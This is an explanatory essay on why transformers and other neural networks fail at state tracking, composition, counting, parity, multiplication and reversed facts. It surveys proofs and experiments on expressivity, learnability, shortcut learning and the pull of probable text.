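Gated DeltaNet's successive updates can be combined in pairs, like the shuffles in the table of cups, so training does not have to process them one by one. This qualifies Merrill and Sabharwal's expectation about designs suited to large-scale training. A design can escape this particular limit by giving up only a little parallelism, letting the number of successive rounds grow with log n.

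### Composing facts

State tracking is one case of composition, in which the answer to one question becomes part of the next. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) made language models' difficulty with composition widely known. It tested them on logic puzzles about a row of houses, where clues such as "the Englishman lives in the red house" determine who owns which pet.

Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10 percent of those with four of each, and none with five of each. When the researchers trained GPT-3 further on such puzzles, it failed on puzzles larger than those it had trained on. They found the same pattern in multiplication. Dziri suggests that models may approximate what they have seen in training instead of learning the underlying procedure.

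Larger puzzles require longer chains of reasoning, but also a much larger search. Two houses with two attributes allow only 4 arrangements, four with four allow 331,776, and five with five allow about 25 billion. The falling scores could reflect either difficulty, so the puzzles do not isolate composition.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied composition mathematically. Quanta illustrates their problem by asking when Frédéric Chopin's father was born, given that his father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771. A one-layer network can gather information only once, before it has identified the father, so it can't pick out his date of birth. It would have to carry forward the dates of everyone in the text, and with enough people they no longer fit. The group proved that a one-layer transformer can't solve the task if it has fewer parameters than the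 size of the domain, measured in the bits needed to represent the questions.

A second layer removes the difficulty for this question, because the first layer can find the father and the second his date of birth. The difficulty returns with longer chains. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved that transformers with any fixed number of layers can't solve certain compositional tasks once the input is long enough. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026), which extends their result, describes it as showing that a transformer with a constant number of layers needs very wide layers to solve these tasks.

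Unlike the argument about the cups, this proof does not rely on an unproved conjecture, because it rules out only transformers below a certain width, whereas TC⁰ allows circuits of any polynomial size. Peng concludes in the Quanta article that larger models can solve much harder problems, but if the problems grow as well, they become hard again.

Transformers can learn to compose a moderate number of steps. Altabaa and colleagues trained small ones to look up a token's last occurrence, read the token that followed it, look that one up, and repeat this a set number of times. The networks also succeeded on inputs longer than those they were trained on. One of the seven theories had predicted that they would fail, because it does not allow attention to depend on the content of the text.

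### Writing the steps down

These theorems all apply to a single forward pass. A chain of thought adds another pass for every token, and each pass can build on the text written so far. A 40-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 40,000 layers in sequence instead of 40.

This makes tracking the cups easy in principle. The model writes down the arrangement after every swap, and each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. With 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, there are only 1,200 cases to learn, however long the game is. The architecture is unchanged, but the model does more computation while answering, in proportion to the number of swaps.

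Feng and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer of constant size can solve arithmetic problems and equations if it writes out the steps. If it has to give the answer directly, its size must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, under an assumption like the one about TC⁰ and NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) showed that a transformer with a small technical change to its design can solve every state-tracking problem with finitely many states if the number of written steps is proportional to the length of the input. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

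However, *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the length of its chain of thought grows only with log n. Suppose the input has 1,000 items and the model may write ten symbols, each a zero or a one, so that only 1,024 chains are possible. A wide circuit can contain a separate part for each chain, check in parallel which one the model would have written, and output the corresponding answer. Extra width can therefore replace a short chain of thought without the added depth. This doesn't work for longer chains, because the number of possibilities soon exceeds any polynomial.

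A transformer allowed to write as much as it needs can simulate any computation, as Altabaa and colleagues point out when they restrict their own comparison to a single pass. Quanta's article is therefore too broad when it concludes that some compositional problems will always be beyond language models built on transformers. It also concludes that chain of thought merely extends these models' pattern matching, which is an interpretation that none of the proofs establishes.

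The proofs about chain of thought also don't settle whether models can learn to solve these problems. Haotian Ye, who worked on the 2023 proof, cautions that real models will not necessarily solve them. A model has to write out the steps, and those steps have to be useful and correct. To the extent that commercial models wrote out their reasoning first, their poor results on state tracking are hard to attribute to the single-pass theorem.

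### Repeating layers

A network can also gain successive steps without writing anything if it runs the same layers repeatedly, a design called a looped transformer. Suppose one block of layers has learned to combine neighbouring shuffles. Running the block 10 times handles about 1,000 swaps, and 20 times about a million, with the same parameters. If the number of repetitions grows with log n, the theorem about constant depth no longer applies. Merrill and Sabharwal have proved that transformers of logarithmic depth can solve all state-tracking problems with finitely many states.

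For the cups, this would take 20 successive repetitions, while chain of thought would take a million written lines. But nobody can read the intermediate results, and the model has to learn the pairwise method without being shown the steps. With chain of thought, the model can imitate the line-by-line working that people write down, and developers can check it.

Chain of thought and looping a transformer a variable number of times both remedy this by adding computation while the model is answering, not by adding scale. Looping also changes the architecture, whereas chain of thought works with an ordinary transformer. The limit therefore applies to a transformer that runs once, but not to every system that contains one.

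### Attention over long inputs

Long texts also cause trouble within a single layer. Softmax gives every position some weight, however badly it matches, so a large number of irrelevant positions can together outweigh the relevant one. Suppose the right item scores 10 points higher than each of the others. Its weight among n items is

weight = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the right item dominates a thousand others but not a million. The table also gives the score advantage that would keep its weight at 0.96:

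| Items | Weight with an advantage of 10 | Advantage needed for a weight of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.9 |

The necessary advantage rises by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. But the advantage a trained network can produce has a maximum, because its parameters are fixed and its internal values are bounded. Veličković and colleagues (2024) proved that under these conditions attention must spread out as the number of items grows. They demonstrated this by giving longer lists to networks that had learned to pick the largest item in a short one.

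Items that nearly match reduce the right item's weight more than irrelevant ones do. If 10 of the 1,000 items score 2 points below the right one, its weight falls from 0.96 to 0.42. A long contract with many similar clauses can therefore be harder to search than a longer text in which only one passage resembles the question.

Information that receives a small weight can still survive. If the contents of the irrelevant items largely cancel out, a later layer can amplify what remains of the right one. A layer also has several parts, called attention heads, that can search in different ways. The dilution matters most when the irrelevant items push the average in a common direction, or when the remaining signal is too small for the model's numerical precision to capture.

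Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call the effect softmax crowding and name it as one of several reasons why models use much less of a long text than they nominally accept. Two others are that few training texts are very long, so a network gets little practice with distant positions, and that the numbers that encode position become less informative over long distances. Because the shortage of long training texts is a problem with the data, poor results on long texts are not in themselves evidence of a problem with attention.

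Some of Mohsin's theorems are far more general. One shows that for any list of models a computer could generate, there is a computable question-and-answer task on which every model errs at least once. The proof constructs the task so that its correct answers differ from the models' answers. The result applies equally to transformers, recurrent networks and ordinary programs, so it can't help decide whether a particular mistake comes from the architecture.

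Two remedies address the dilution directly. Veličković and colleagues sharpen the attention by multiplying the scores by a factor that depends on how spread out the attention is. Multiplying by 1.69 would raise an advantage of 10 to 16.9 and restore the weight of 0.96 among a million items. Mohsin and colleagues suggest sparse or hierarchical attention, in which the network first selects a small part of the text and then compares items only within it. Narrowing a million items to a thousand has the same effect, provided the right item is among the thousand.

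### Counting with averages

Attention produces averages, and you can't tell from an average how many items went into it. Attending to four identical mugs gives the same result as attending to one or forty. To count the mugs, the network needs something to compare them with.

One solution is to let attention include a single neutral position that contributes zero. If each of k mugs contributes one, the average is k/(k + 1). That gives 0.80 for four mugs and 0.83 for five, which are easy to tell apart. Larger exact counts are harder to separate. The values for 18 and 19 are 0.947 and 0.950, and a common 16-bit number format stores both as 0.949. Real networks can spread a count over many numbers and carry out the sums more precisely, so 18 is not a general limit.

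Barbero and colleagues (2024) proved that if two texts are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, a transformer produces almost the same numbers at the final position for both when the texts are long enough. With limited precision, the network can no longer distinguish them. This affects copying as well as counting, since a model that can't tell two inputs apart can't reproduce both correctly. Inserting extra tokens, such as separators in a long run of identical symbols, helped keep the inputs distinct.

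Yehudai and colleagues (2024) studied how large a network must be to count how often a given token occurs. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, it can keep a separate tally for each token. With fewer dimensions, the tallies interfere, much as features do when they share neurons in an image classifier. The network can still use attention to single out the relevant token, but it must then recover the count from an average, and in their construction the part of the network that does this must grow with the length of the text.

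A network can answer some questions by taking an average. For example, a sequence of ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros if its average exceeds one half. Some theories assume that each position attends to just one other position, and they predict that transformers can't do this task. But Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers that learned it and also succeeded on longer sequences.

Dilution and rounding don't explain why a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry" after spelling it out, or four mugs in the foreground of a picture, because the numbers are too small for either to matter much. For long lists, the simplest remedy is to number the items while reading them. Each step then requires only the last number and the next item, so the model no longer has to recover a total from an average.

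Changing how a network encodes position can help as well. Quanta describes an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. When they included extra information about each digit's place in the number, the network added 100-digit numbers with 98 percent accuracy, compared with about 3 percent without it.

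## Solutions a network could hold but training does not find

The standard example of the gap between expressivity and learnability is parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person can go through the string and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and can then handle longer strings than they trained on. Transformers have great difficulty learning it, although parity is in TC⁰ and the theorems about depth don't rule it out.

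### A solution built by hand

The first explanation was that transformers have limited expressivity. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that changing one symbol in a string of length n changes a transformer's output by at most a constant divided by n, because attention averages over the whole string. But changing any symbol flips the parity. The transformer must therefore give nearly the same output for two long strings that differ by one symbol and have opposite parity, and its confidence in either answer falls towards 50 percent as strings get longer.

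Hahn also proved that simplified transformers, whose attention picks only the best-matching position, cannot compute parity at every length. Both results concern very long strings. Hahn pointed out that for any maximum length, some transformer makes no mistakes up to that length.

Ordinary attention can do better, because a tiny difference in output is enough for a correct answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, chose the parameters of a two-layer transformer by hand. For a string with k ones, it works in three steps:

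1. The first layer's attention spreads evenly over all n positions, which gives the average k/n.
2. Each position i compares k/n with its own number, i/n. They agree only at position k, and the network marks that position.
3. In the second layer, one attention head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. Subtracting the second result from the first gives a positive number if the mark is at an odd position.

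This network was right on every test string, up to 1,000 symbols long. At that length, however, its output gives the correct answer a probability of only about 0.5000005. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers at each position, can increase this margin over 0.5.

The construction has some impractical features, such as position numbers that depend on the length of the string. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) removed these in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* by using four layers. They also proved that one layer is never enough. Large language models have dozens of layers, so they are unlikely to fail on short strings because of a lack of expressivity.

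### Why gradient descent misses it

Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their construction, but none learned parity under any settings they tried. To see why, they varied the weight that computes k/n in the hand-built network. Its correct value is 1. If it is 1.002 instead, the network marks position 501 for a string with 500 ones and gives the wrong answer. At 1.004, it marks position 502 and is right again. As the weight changes, the error rises and falls so rapidly that its slope gives almost no indication of where the correct value lies.

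Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer that computes parity on long strings has a similar problem. They define a task's sensitivity on a string as the number of symbols that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity, this is always n, the length of the string. Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros has an average sensitivity of only about √n, because a single symbol matters only when the counts are nearly equal.

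To measure how brittle a solution is, they nudge all the parameters slightly in a random direction:

sharpness = average of (output after the nudge − output before)²

If the correct outputs are +1 and −1, the sharpness of a wide network that computes parity approaches 1 on long strings, however small the nudge to its weights. The sharpness would be the same if the nudged network always answered 0, halfway between odd and even. The solution therefore sits in an extremely narrow valley in the loss, surrounded by weights that compute much less sensitive functions.

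Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols. For parity, sharpness grew steadily with length, while for the less sensitive tasks it was orders of magnitude lower and barely grew. Parity on short strings is hard for a transformer to learn, but some of the networks did learn it. On strings of 25 symbols, their loss fell suddenly, just as sharpness rose.

The difficulty disappears if the network writes the parity so far after each symbol, because each step then depends only on the previous result and the next symbol. With these steps written out, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 symbols. Chain of thought helps here by making a solution easier to find, whereas for the shuffled cups it supplied successive steps that a single forward pass lacked.

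Hahn and Rofin's proof describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes. It also assumes that every position can attend to every other, while chatbots attend only to earlier text. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied the start of training, when parameters are random. They proved that, for long enough inputs, such a transformer almost surely computes a function whose output, for at least some strings, stays the same whichever single symbol is changed. Parity has no such strings, and neither does the trivial task of reporting the first symbol.

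Kövér and colleagues' claim that both tasks are provably unlearnable holds only if one network must handle strings of every length. Transformers learn to report the first symbol of strings at the lengths they train on, but they can fail on longer ones. When Chiang and Cholak trained a transformer on strings of 10 symbols and tested it on strings of 1,000, it did hardly better than guessing. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length solved this problem.

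In a harder version of parity, only some of the symbols count, and the network isn't told which. If three symbols count, a network that has found only one or two of them can still do no better than guess randomly, so finding part of the solution doesn't lower the loss. Other architectures besides transformers face this obstacle too. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies one built as a tree of small tables. Its loss on parity has no false minima, yet training can stall halfway because every path downhill starts out extremely flat. Intermediate results also help with this version of parity. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), revealing one of three relevant bits turns the task into a two-bit parity, which a model can learn from far fewer examples.

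### Learning to multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure in school arithmetic. They trained transformers with two layers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any working. The network gave the digits of the answer from right to left, as people do on paper. For 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the calculation goes as follows:

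| Digit, from the right | Products to add | Total with carry | Digit written | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | learned early |
| 2 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 6 | learned early |
| 3 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 19 | 9 | learned later |
| 4 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 49 | 9 | never learned |
| 5 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 27 | 7 | never learned |
| 6 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 17 | 7 | never learned |
| 7 | 8×5 | 41 | 1 | never learned |
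| 8 | none | 4 | 4 | learned early |

The middle digits are the hardest because they depend on many products and on the carries from earlier columns. After ordinary training, the network got about 81 percent of individual digits right but fewer than 1 percent of complete answers. Training it for more than four times as long did not help, and a network with 12 layers did no better.

The same two-layer design reached 100 percent when it was trained differently. At first, each training example included the written working between the question and the answer. After every pass through the examples, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. The network had to do more and more of the calculation internally, but it started from a method that already worked.

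Bai and colleagues then examined how this network multiplies. In the first layer, attention heads at a given position in the text pick out pairs of digits, one from each number, and store information about their product there. The second layer collects the products it needs for the current digit from the positions where they are stored. A probe could read the running total, the third column of the table, from the successful network much more accurately than from the one that failed.

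This suggested a simpler remedy. The researchers kept the ordinary examples but also trained two attention heads to predict the running totals:

loss = usual loss + λ × (average squared error of the predicted totals)

Here λ is a constant that sets the weight of the extra term. With this addition, the two-layer network got 99 percent of answers right without seeing any written working. Its architecture could evidently hold a solution, but training with the usual loss did not find it.

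The evidence about scale is weaker. The study tested only one larger network, and all its networks trained on 80,800 of 81 million possible problems. Bai and colleagues also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95 percent in earlier work. Its training may not be comparable, but that result is hard to reconcile with the claim in University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a news article about the study, that a model stays stuck however large it gets. The article attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store intermediate results, although the successful networks had the same architecture as the one that failed.

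Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, attributes transformers' difficulty with multiplication to how the problem is presented. In a line of text, the digits that must be multiplied can be far apart. Wei instead arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned to multiply by repeatedly updating each cell from the cells around it. Trained on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without an error.

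A transformer with 6,625 parameters received the same grids and training. It learned each single step perfectly but failed completely when it had to repeat the steps on larger grids. Wei attributes this failure to softmax spreading attention differently when there are more cells. Architecture clearly matters in this comparison, but both networks were given the products already computed, and their training showed them the correct next state of the grid at every step. The experiment therefore did not test whether either network would discover the method from questions and answers alone.

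### Texture instead of shape

When training fails on parity or multiplication, the loss stays high, so the failure is easy to notice. But a network can also reach a low loss by relying on a shortcut, a clue that predicts the right answer on the training data but not in general.

Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs labelled it an elephant. They repeated the test with many such mixtures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape answer about 96 percent of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave it 22 percent of the time.

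The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what a picture showed. After training on these, the same kind of network chose the shape 81 percent of the time. This kind of network could recognise objects by shape, but the original photographs had not required it to. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) traced part of the preference for texture to the common practice of cropping training photographs at random, which often cuts off an object's outline.

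Preference for shape is also stronger in much larger models. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, on about 4 billion images. It chose the shape 87 percent of the time, narrowing the gap with people from 74 percentage points to 9. ViT-22B differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, size and training data, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered most. But it suggests that texture bias is probably not an architectural limit of neural networks in general.

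### When an easy clue is good enough

Shortcuts remain a problem in fields where few people can check the answers by eye. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in two kinds of images of the same prostate tissue. One kind showed the tissue stained with dye, as pathologists normally see it. The other recorded how strongly each point absorbed ten wavelengths of infrared light, which reveals more about the tissue's chemistry.

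The networks classified only 76.4 percent of the infrared images correctly, compared with 83.9 percent of the stained ones. The infrared images contained enough information for the networks to do better. When another network converted them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on those reached 83.2 percent.

To find out what the classifiers were using, Oh and colleagues averaged each image into a single colour, removing all shapes and textures, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on stained images but by less than half a point on infrared images. The infrared networks had relied almost entirely on average colour and were especially poor at finding small tumours, which hardly affect the average.

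The researchers attribute this to colour. Simple colour information was enough to classify about 83 percent of the infrared training images correctly. Few errors remained to push the network towards learning shapes, and it corrected many of those with patterns that did not hold for new patients. Colour alone worked less well for the stained images, so the network had to learn more than colour.

Changing the architecture helped little. Three newer designs, including a transformer, scored between 77.3 and 78.9 percent. The best general method for discouraging shortcuts during training reached 80.4 percent. These gains are uncertain because the results varied by several points with the choice of patients. A network that received both the infrared image and its artificial stained version did best, at 84.7 percent. More capacity alone would probably not help, because the infrared networks left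 much of their existing capacity unused.

### Recombining known parts

People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) called this property of thought systematicity and used it to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They argued that a system that builds sentences from symbols according to rules can represent both sentences if it can represent either. A neural network, in their view, might learn both but might just as well learn only one, because nothing in its architecture ensures systematicity. They did not claim that networks could never behave systematically.

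Lake and Baroni (2018) turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates simple commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. When the training commands were a random sample, recurrent networks translated more than 99 percent of the remaining commands correctly. The researchers then trained networks on many combinations of other verbs but showed them "jump" only by itself. Anyone who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the best network translated only about 1 percent of the new "jump" commands correctly.

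Five years later, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that a standard transformer could match people on a similar task. They trained it on many small exercises, each with its own invented language. A word might mean a red circle in one exercise and "repeat three times" in the next, so memorising meanings did not help. The network had to infer each word's meaning from a few examples and combine the words in new ways. On a test with new meanings, the network followed the rules in about 82 percent of its answers and people in about 81 percent. A version trained for SCAN made almost no errors on the "jump" commands.

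The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, so neither a special architecture nor great scale was necessary. It is less clear whether this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network recombined words systematically because the researchers designed training that rewarded it, which fits the claim that the architecture alone does not ensure systematicity. But people also practice combining words for years, so their systematicity may depend partly on experience.

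The match with people also has limits. Lake and Baroni deliberately included typical human mistakes in some of the training examples, so the network's similar mistakes are not surprising. More importantly, the network failed on every test item that required a new sentence structure or a longer output than those in its training. People can extend familiar patterns, but the network had only learned to put new words into them.

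### Solving every puzzle but the easiest

In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model to solve the puzzle, using a million texts. Each text listed a random starting board and then the moves that a conventional program, the teacher, made to solve it.

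The model then solved 99.9 percent of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made the same moves as the teacher. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards, so the model could not have done this by memorising its training examples. But when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was blocked. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

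The choice of training boards explains this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, and only two of the ten trillion boards are a single move away. Even a million times as many random boards would probably not include either of those two. Adding more random boards would therefore be a very inefficient fix, while deliberately adding easy ones would give the model direct practice.

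Missing data is not quite the whole explanation. Every training solution passes through a nearly solved board just before it ends, so a model that had learned to work out the current board and choose a move from it should recognise the same board at the start. But these later boards aren't written out in the texts, so the model may have learned a method that depends on how the solution began. Either method could produce its near-perfect score on random boards.

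### Uneven ability in an even smaller network

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) studied recurrent networks with about 40,000 parameters on a task where every correct answer is known. In each round, the network reads four numbers, each assigned to one of five slots. Only the total in the first slot matters. The round is low if that total is at most 12, high if it is at least 24, and neutral otherwise. A high round switches a hidden mode on, a low round switches it off, and a neutral round leaves it unchanged. The network must predict the chances that the next round will be low, neutral or high, which depend on the mode.

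The average error was more than thirty times below the limit Tsiokos had set. But on some specially constructed sequences, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25, the full difference between the two modes. The network was therefore predicting as if the other mode were in effect.

Tsiokos also tested three networks on all 24,435 possible sets of totals. The networks misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of these, and all but 40 of the errors were within one unit of a cutoff. Totals this close to a cutoff were common in training, unlike the easy boards in Bhatia's puzzle. They made up 17 percent of neutral rounds and 46 percent of high ones, and adding more of them did not reliably fix the errors.

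A probe could read the first slot's total from the network's internal numbers 97 to 98 percent of the time, so the network had most of the information it needed. The form of the information also mattered. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals, three networks made 0, 0 and 2 category errors if each possible total had its own input unit, but 317, 121 and 10 if the totals were given as ordinary numbers. Tsiokos suggests that it may be hard for a network to draw a sharp line between neighbouring numbers such as 12 and 13.

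Training with the usual loss can destroy correct intermediate results as well as fail to find them, as it did in the multiplication study. Tsiokos started with three networks that computed the totals correctly for all 1,555 possible sequences of numbers in a slot, then continued training them only on the final prediction. After a single update, they computed 393, 5 and 518 of the sequences correctly. When Tsiokos kept the prediction error from changing the part of the network that computed the totals, all 1,555 stayed correct.

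These results come from one artificial task with three networks per condition, so they may not carry over to large models. Tsiokos also examined 42 sequences on which the predictions were clearly wrong, and linked 20 to a misread round and 3 to the network's memory of earlier rounds. The cause of the other 19 remains unknown.

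## The pull of probable text and facts learned in one direction

A language model can make mistakes because it does its training task well, unlike the networks that never learned to multiply, which did badly at theirs. The model is trained to predict text, but people use it for other things. This mismatch can make it produce a likely sentence instead of a correct one, and helps explain why a model that can name an actor's mother may be unable to name the actor when given the mother's name.

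### A likely sentence against a correct one

For a text of T tokens, the pretraining loss is

loss = −(1/T) × sum over t of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the model's probability for token xₜ given the tokens before it. The formula doesn't measure truth, so assigning a correct answer higher probability lowers the loss only where the training text contains that answer.

This can cause errors even when a task has exactly one right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, explain why with Bayes' rule:

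p(answer | question) is proportional to p(question | answer) × p(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. A cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet turns "chanted" into "punagrq" and "changed" into "punatrq". A model that decoded perfectly would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so it wouldn't matter how common the answers were. But suppose a model receives "punagrq" and gives "chanted" a fit of 0.9 and "changed" a fit of 0.1, while "changed" is 100 times as common in that sentence. The products are 0.9 for "chanted" and 10 for "changed", so the model has a 92 percent chance of picking the wrong word.

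The numbers are invented, but GPT-4 made this mistake. When it decoded a sentence about names that were "chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". McCoy and colleagues made such sentences by replacing one word of a probable sentence with an unlikely one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the probable sentence more often than they gave the correct one.

If this explanation is right, the errors should become rarer as a model gets better at the task, as they would if the cause were a lack of scale. With a fit of 0.999 for "chanted" and 0.001 for "changed", the right word would have a 91 percent probability. McCoy and colleagues also expect the same bias in any system that models the statistics of text, not only in transformers.

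### Ciphers, lists and counts

McCoy and colleagues chose 11 tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve, and gave them to Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3 and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They kept the procedure the same and varied how probable the correct answer was as text. A probable answer might be an ordinary sentence, and an improbable one a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent:

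| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the 13-place cipher | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | 97 | 53 |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |

The probability of the question mattered much less. The main exception was the task of giving public figures' birthdays, which a model can't work out from the question and must have seen in training.

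Models also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. Shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet is a popular way to hide spoilers online, but a shift of 12 is rare. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3 percent for any other shift. A person who can undo a shift of 13 can also undo a shift of 12. When GPT-4 failed, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as "To be or not to be" for a message about a university professor. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method.

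Counting the words in a list gave a similar result. Accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten, which are common in text. The difficulty of recovering a count from attention's average can't explain these peaks, because that difficulty should make 30 harder than 29. For every model except Llama 3, accuracy depended more on how common the number was than on how large it was.

The researchers asked for answers directly, and they claim only that some cases are harder than others, not that models can't solve them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought. o1 was far better than earlier models at the rare tasks. For example, it was 99.9 percent accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, compared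 with 100 percent for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length. The model wrote more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also wrote more when it formed acronyms from second letters, although its accuracy hardly changed. So extra computation while answering can compensate for a difficulty without removing it. Some differences between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

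Reinforcement learning and a chain of thought thus reduced the pull of probable text but did not remove it. OpenAI has not published o1's design, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training, size and computation while answering. It is also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are about two years newer.

### Familiar puzzles and Alice's brother

A familiar puzzle with a changed detail creates the same conflict as the altered sentences. In a well-known riddle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a small boat. If the farmer has only a goat, one crossing is enough, but the text that usually follows such an opening describes several crossings. A model that relies on probable text would tend to give the long solution, much as vision-language models answered "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged animal had.

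Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) studied an even simpler puzzle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has a given number of brothers and sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers made four variations by changing only the numbers, all seven or below, and asked each question at least 30 times.

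GPT-4 was nearly always right on one variation and nearly always wrong on another. GPT-4o did best on average, at 59 percent, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 51 percent and GPT-4 at 48 percent. Most models stayed below 40 percent, and some never gave a correct answer. On the variations where models did poorly, the most common answers were wrong numbers, so taking a majority vote over repeated attempts would not help.

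In one control question, the models had to say how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, M + 1, and requires noticing that Alice is a girl. Models that scored close to zero on the original puzzle did well on this question, with little difference between variations. Trouble with reading the numbers, adding them or understanding family relations therefore can't explain the failures.

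Once the puzzle was public, good scores on it became hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, answered nearly all four variations correctly but did much worse on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the puzzle had entered its training data. To test this, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on examples of the original puzzle. It then answered nearly all of the original questions correctly, up from almost none, but still did poorly on the version with Alice and Bob. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's scores, though the experiment doesn't show that it did.

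Models trained to reason at length did better, but the accuracy of many still fluctuated when the numbers in the problem changed. On a version about friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning scored 0.3 percent, despite solving 94 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a test of advanced high-school mathematics. The accuracy of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, fluctuated little and averaged above 70 percent across the friends version and two harder ones.

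R1's developers made it by training DeepSeek-V3 further, without changing the architecture or the number of parameters, and it did far better than V3. This is good evidence against an architectural limit. It is less certain here that the pull of probable text explains the errors, because nobody measured whether the wrong numbers were the more probable text. The published tests end with models from 2025, so they don't establish how the leading models of late 2026 would do. The puzzle also has few variations, and a good score on the original wording would now mean little.

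### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't do this. They invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and trained GPT-3 further on 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others.

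When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right description 50 percent of the time and the right name 96.7 percent of the time. When the question reversed that order, its accuracy was 0.0 and 0.1 percent. The model had not learned even a weak association, since it assigned the correct name for a description no higher a probability than a random name from the same data.

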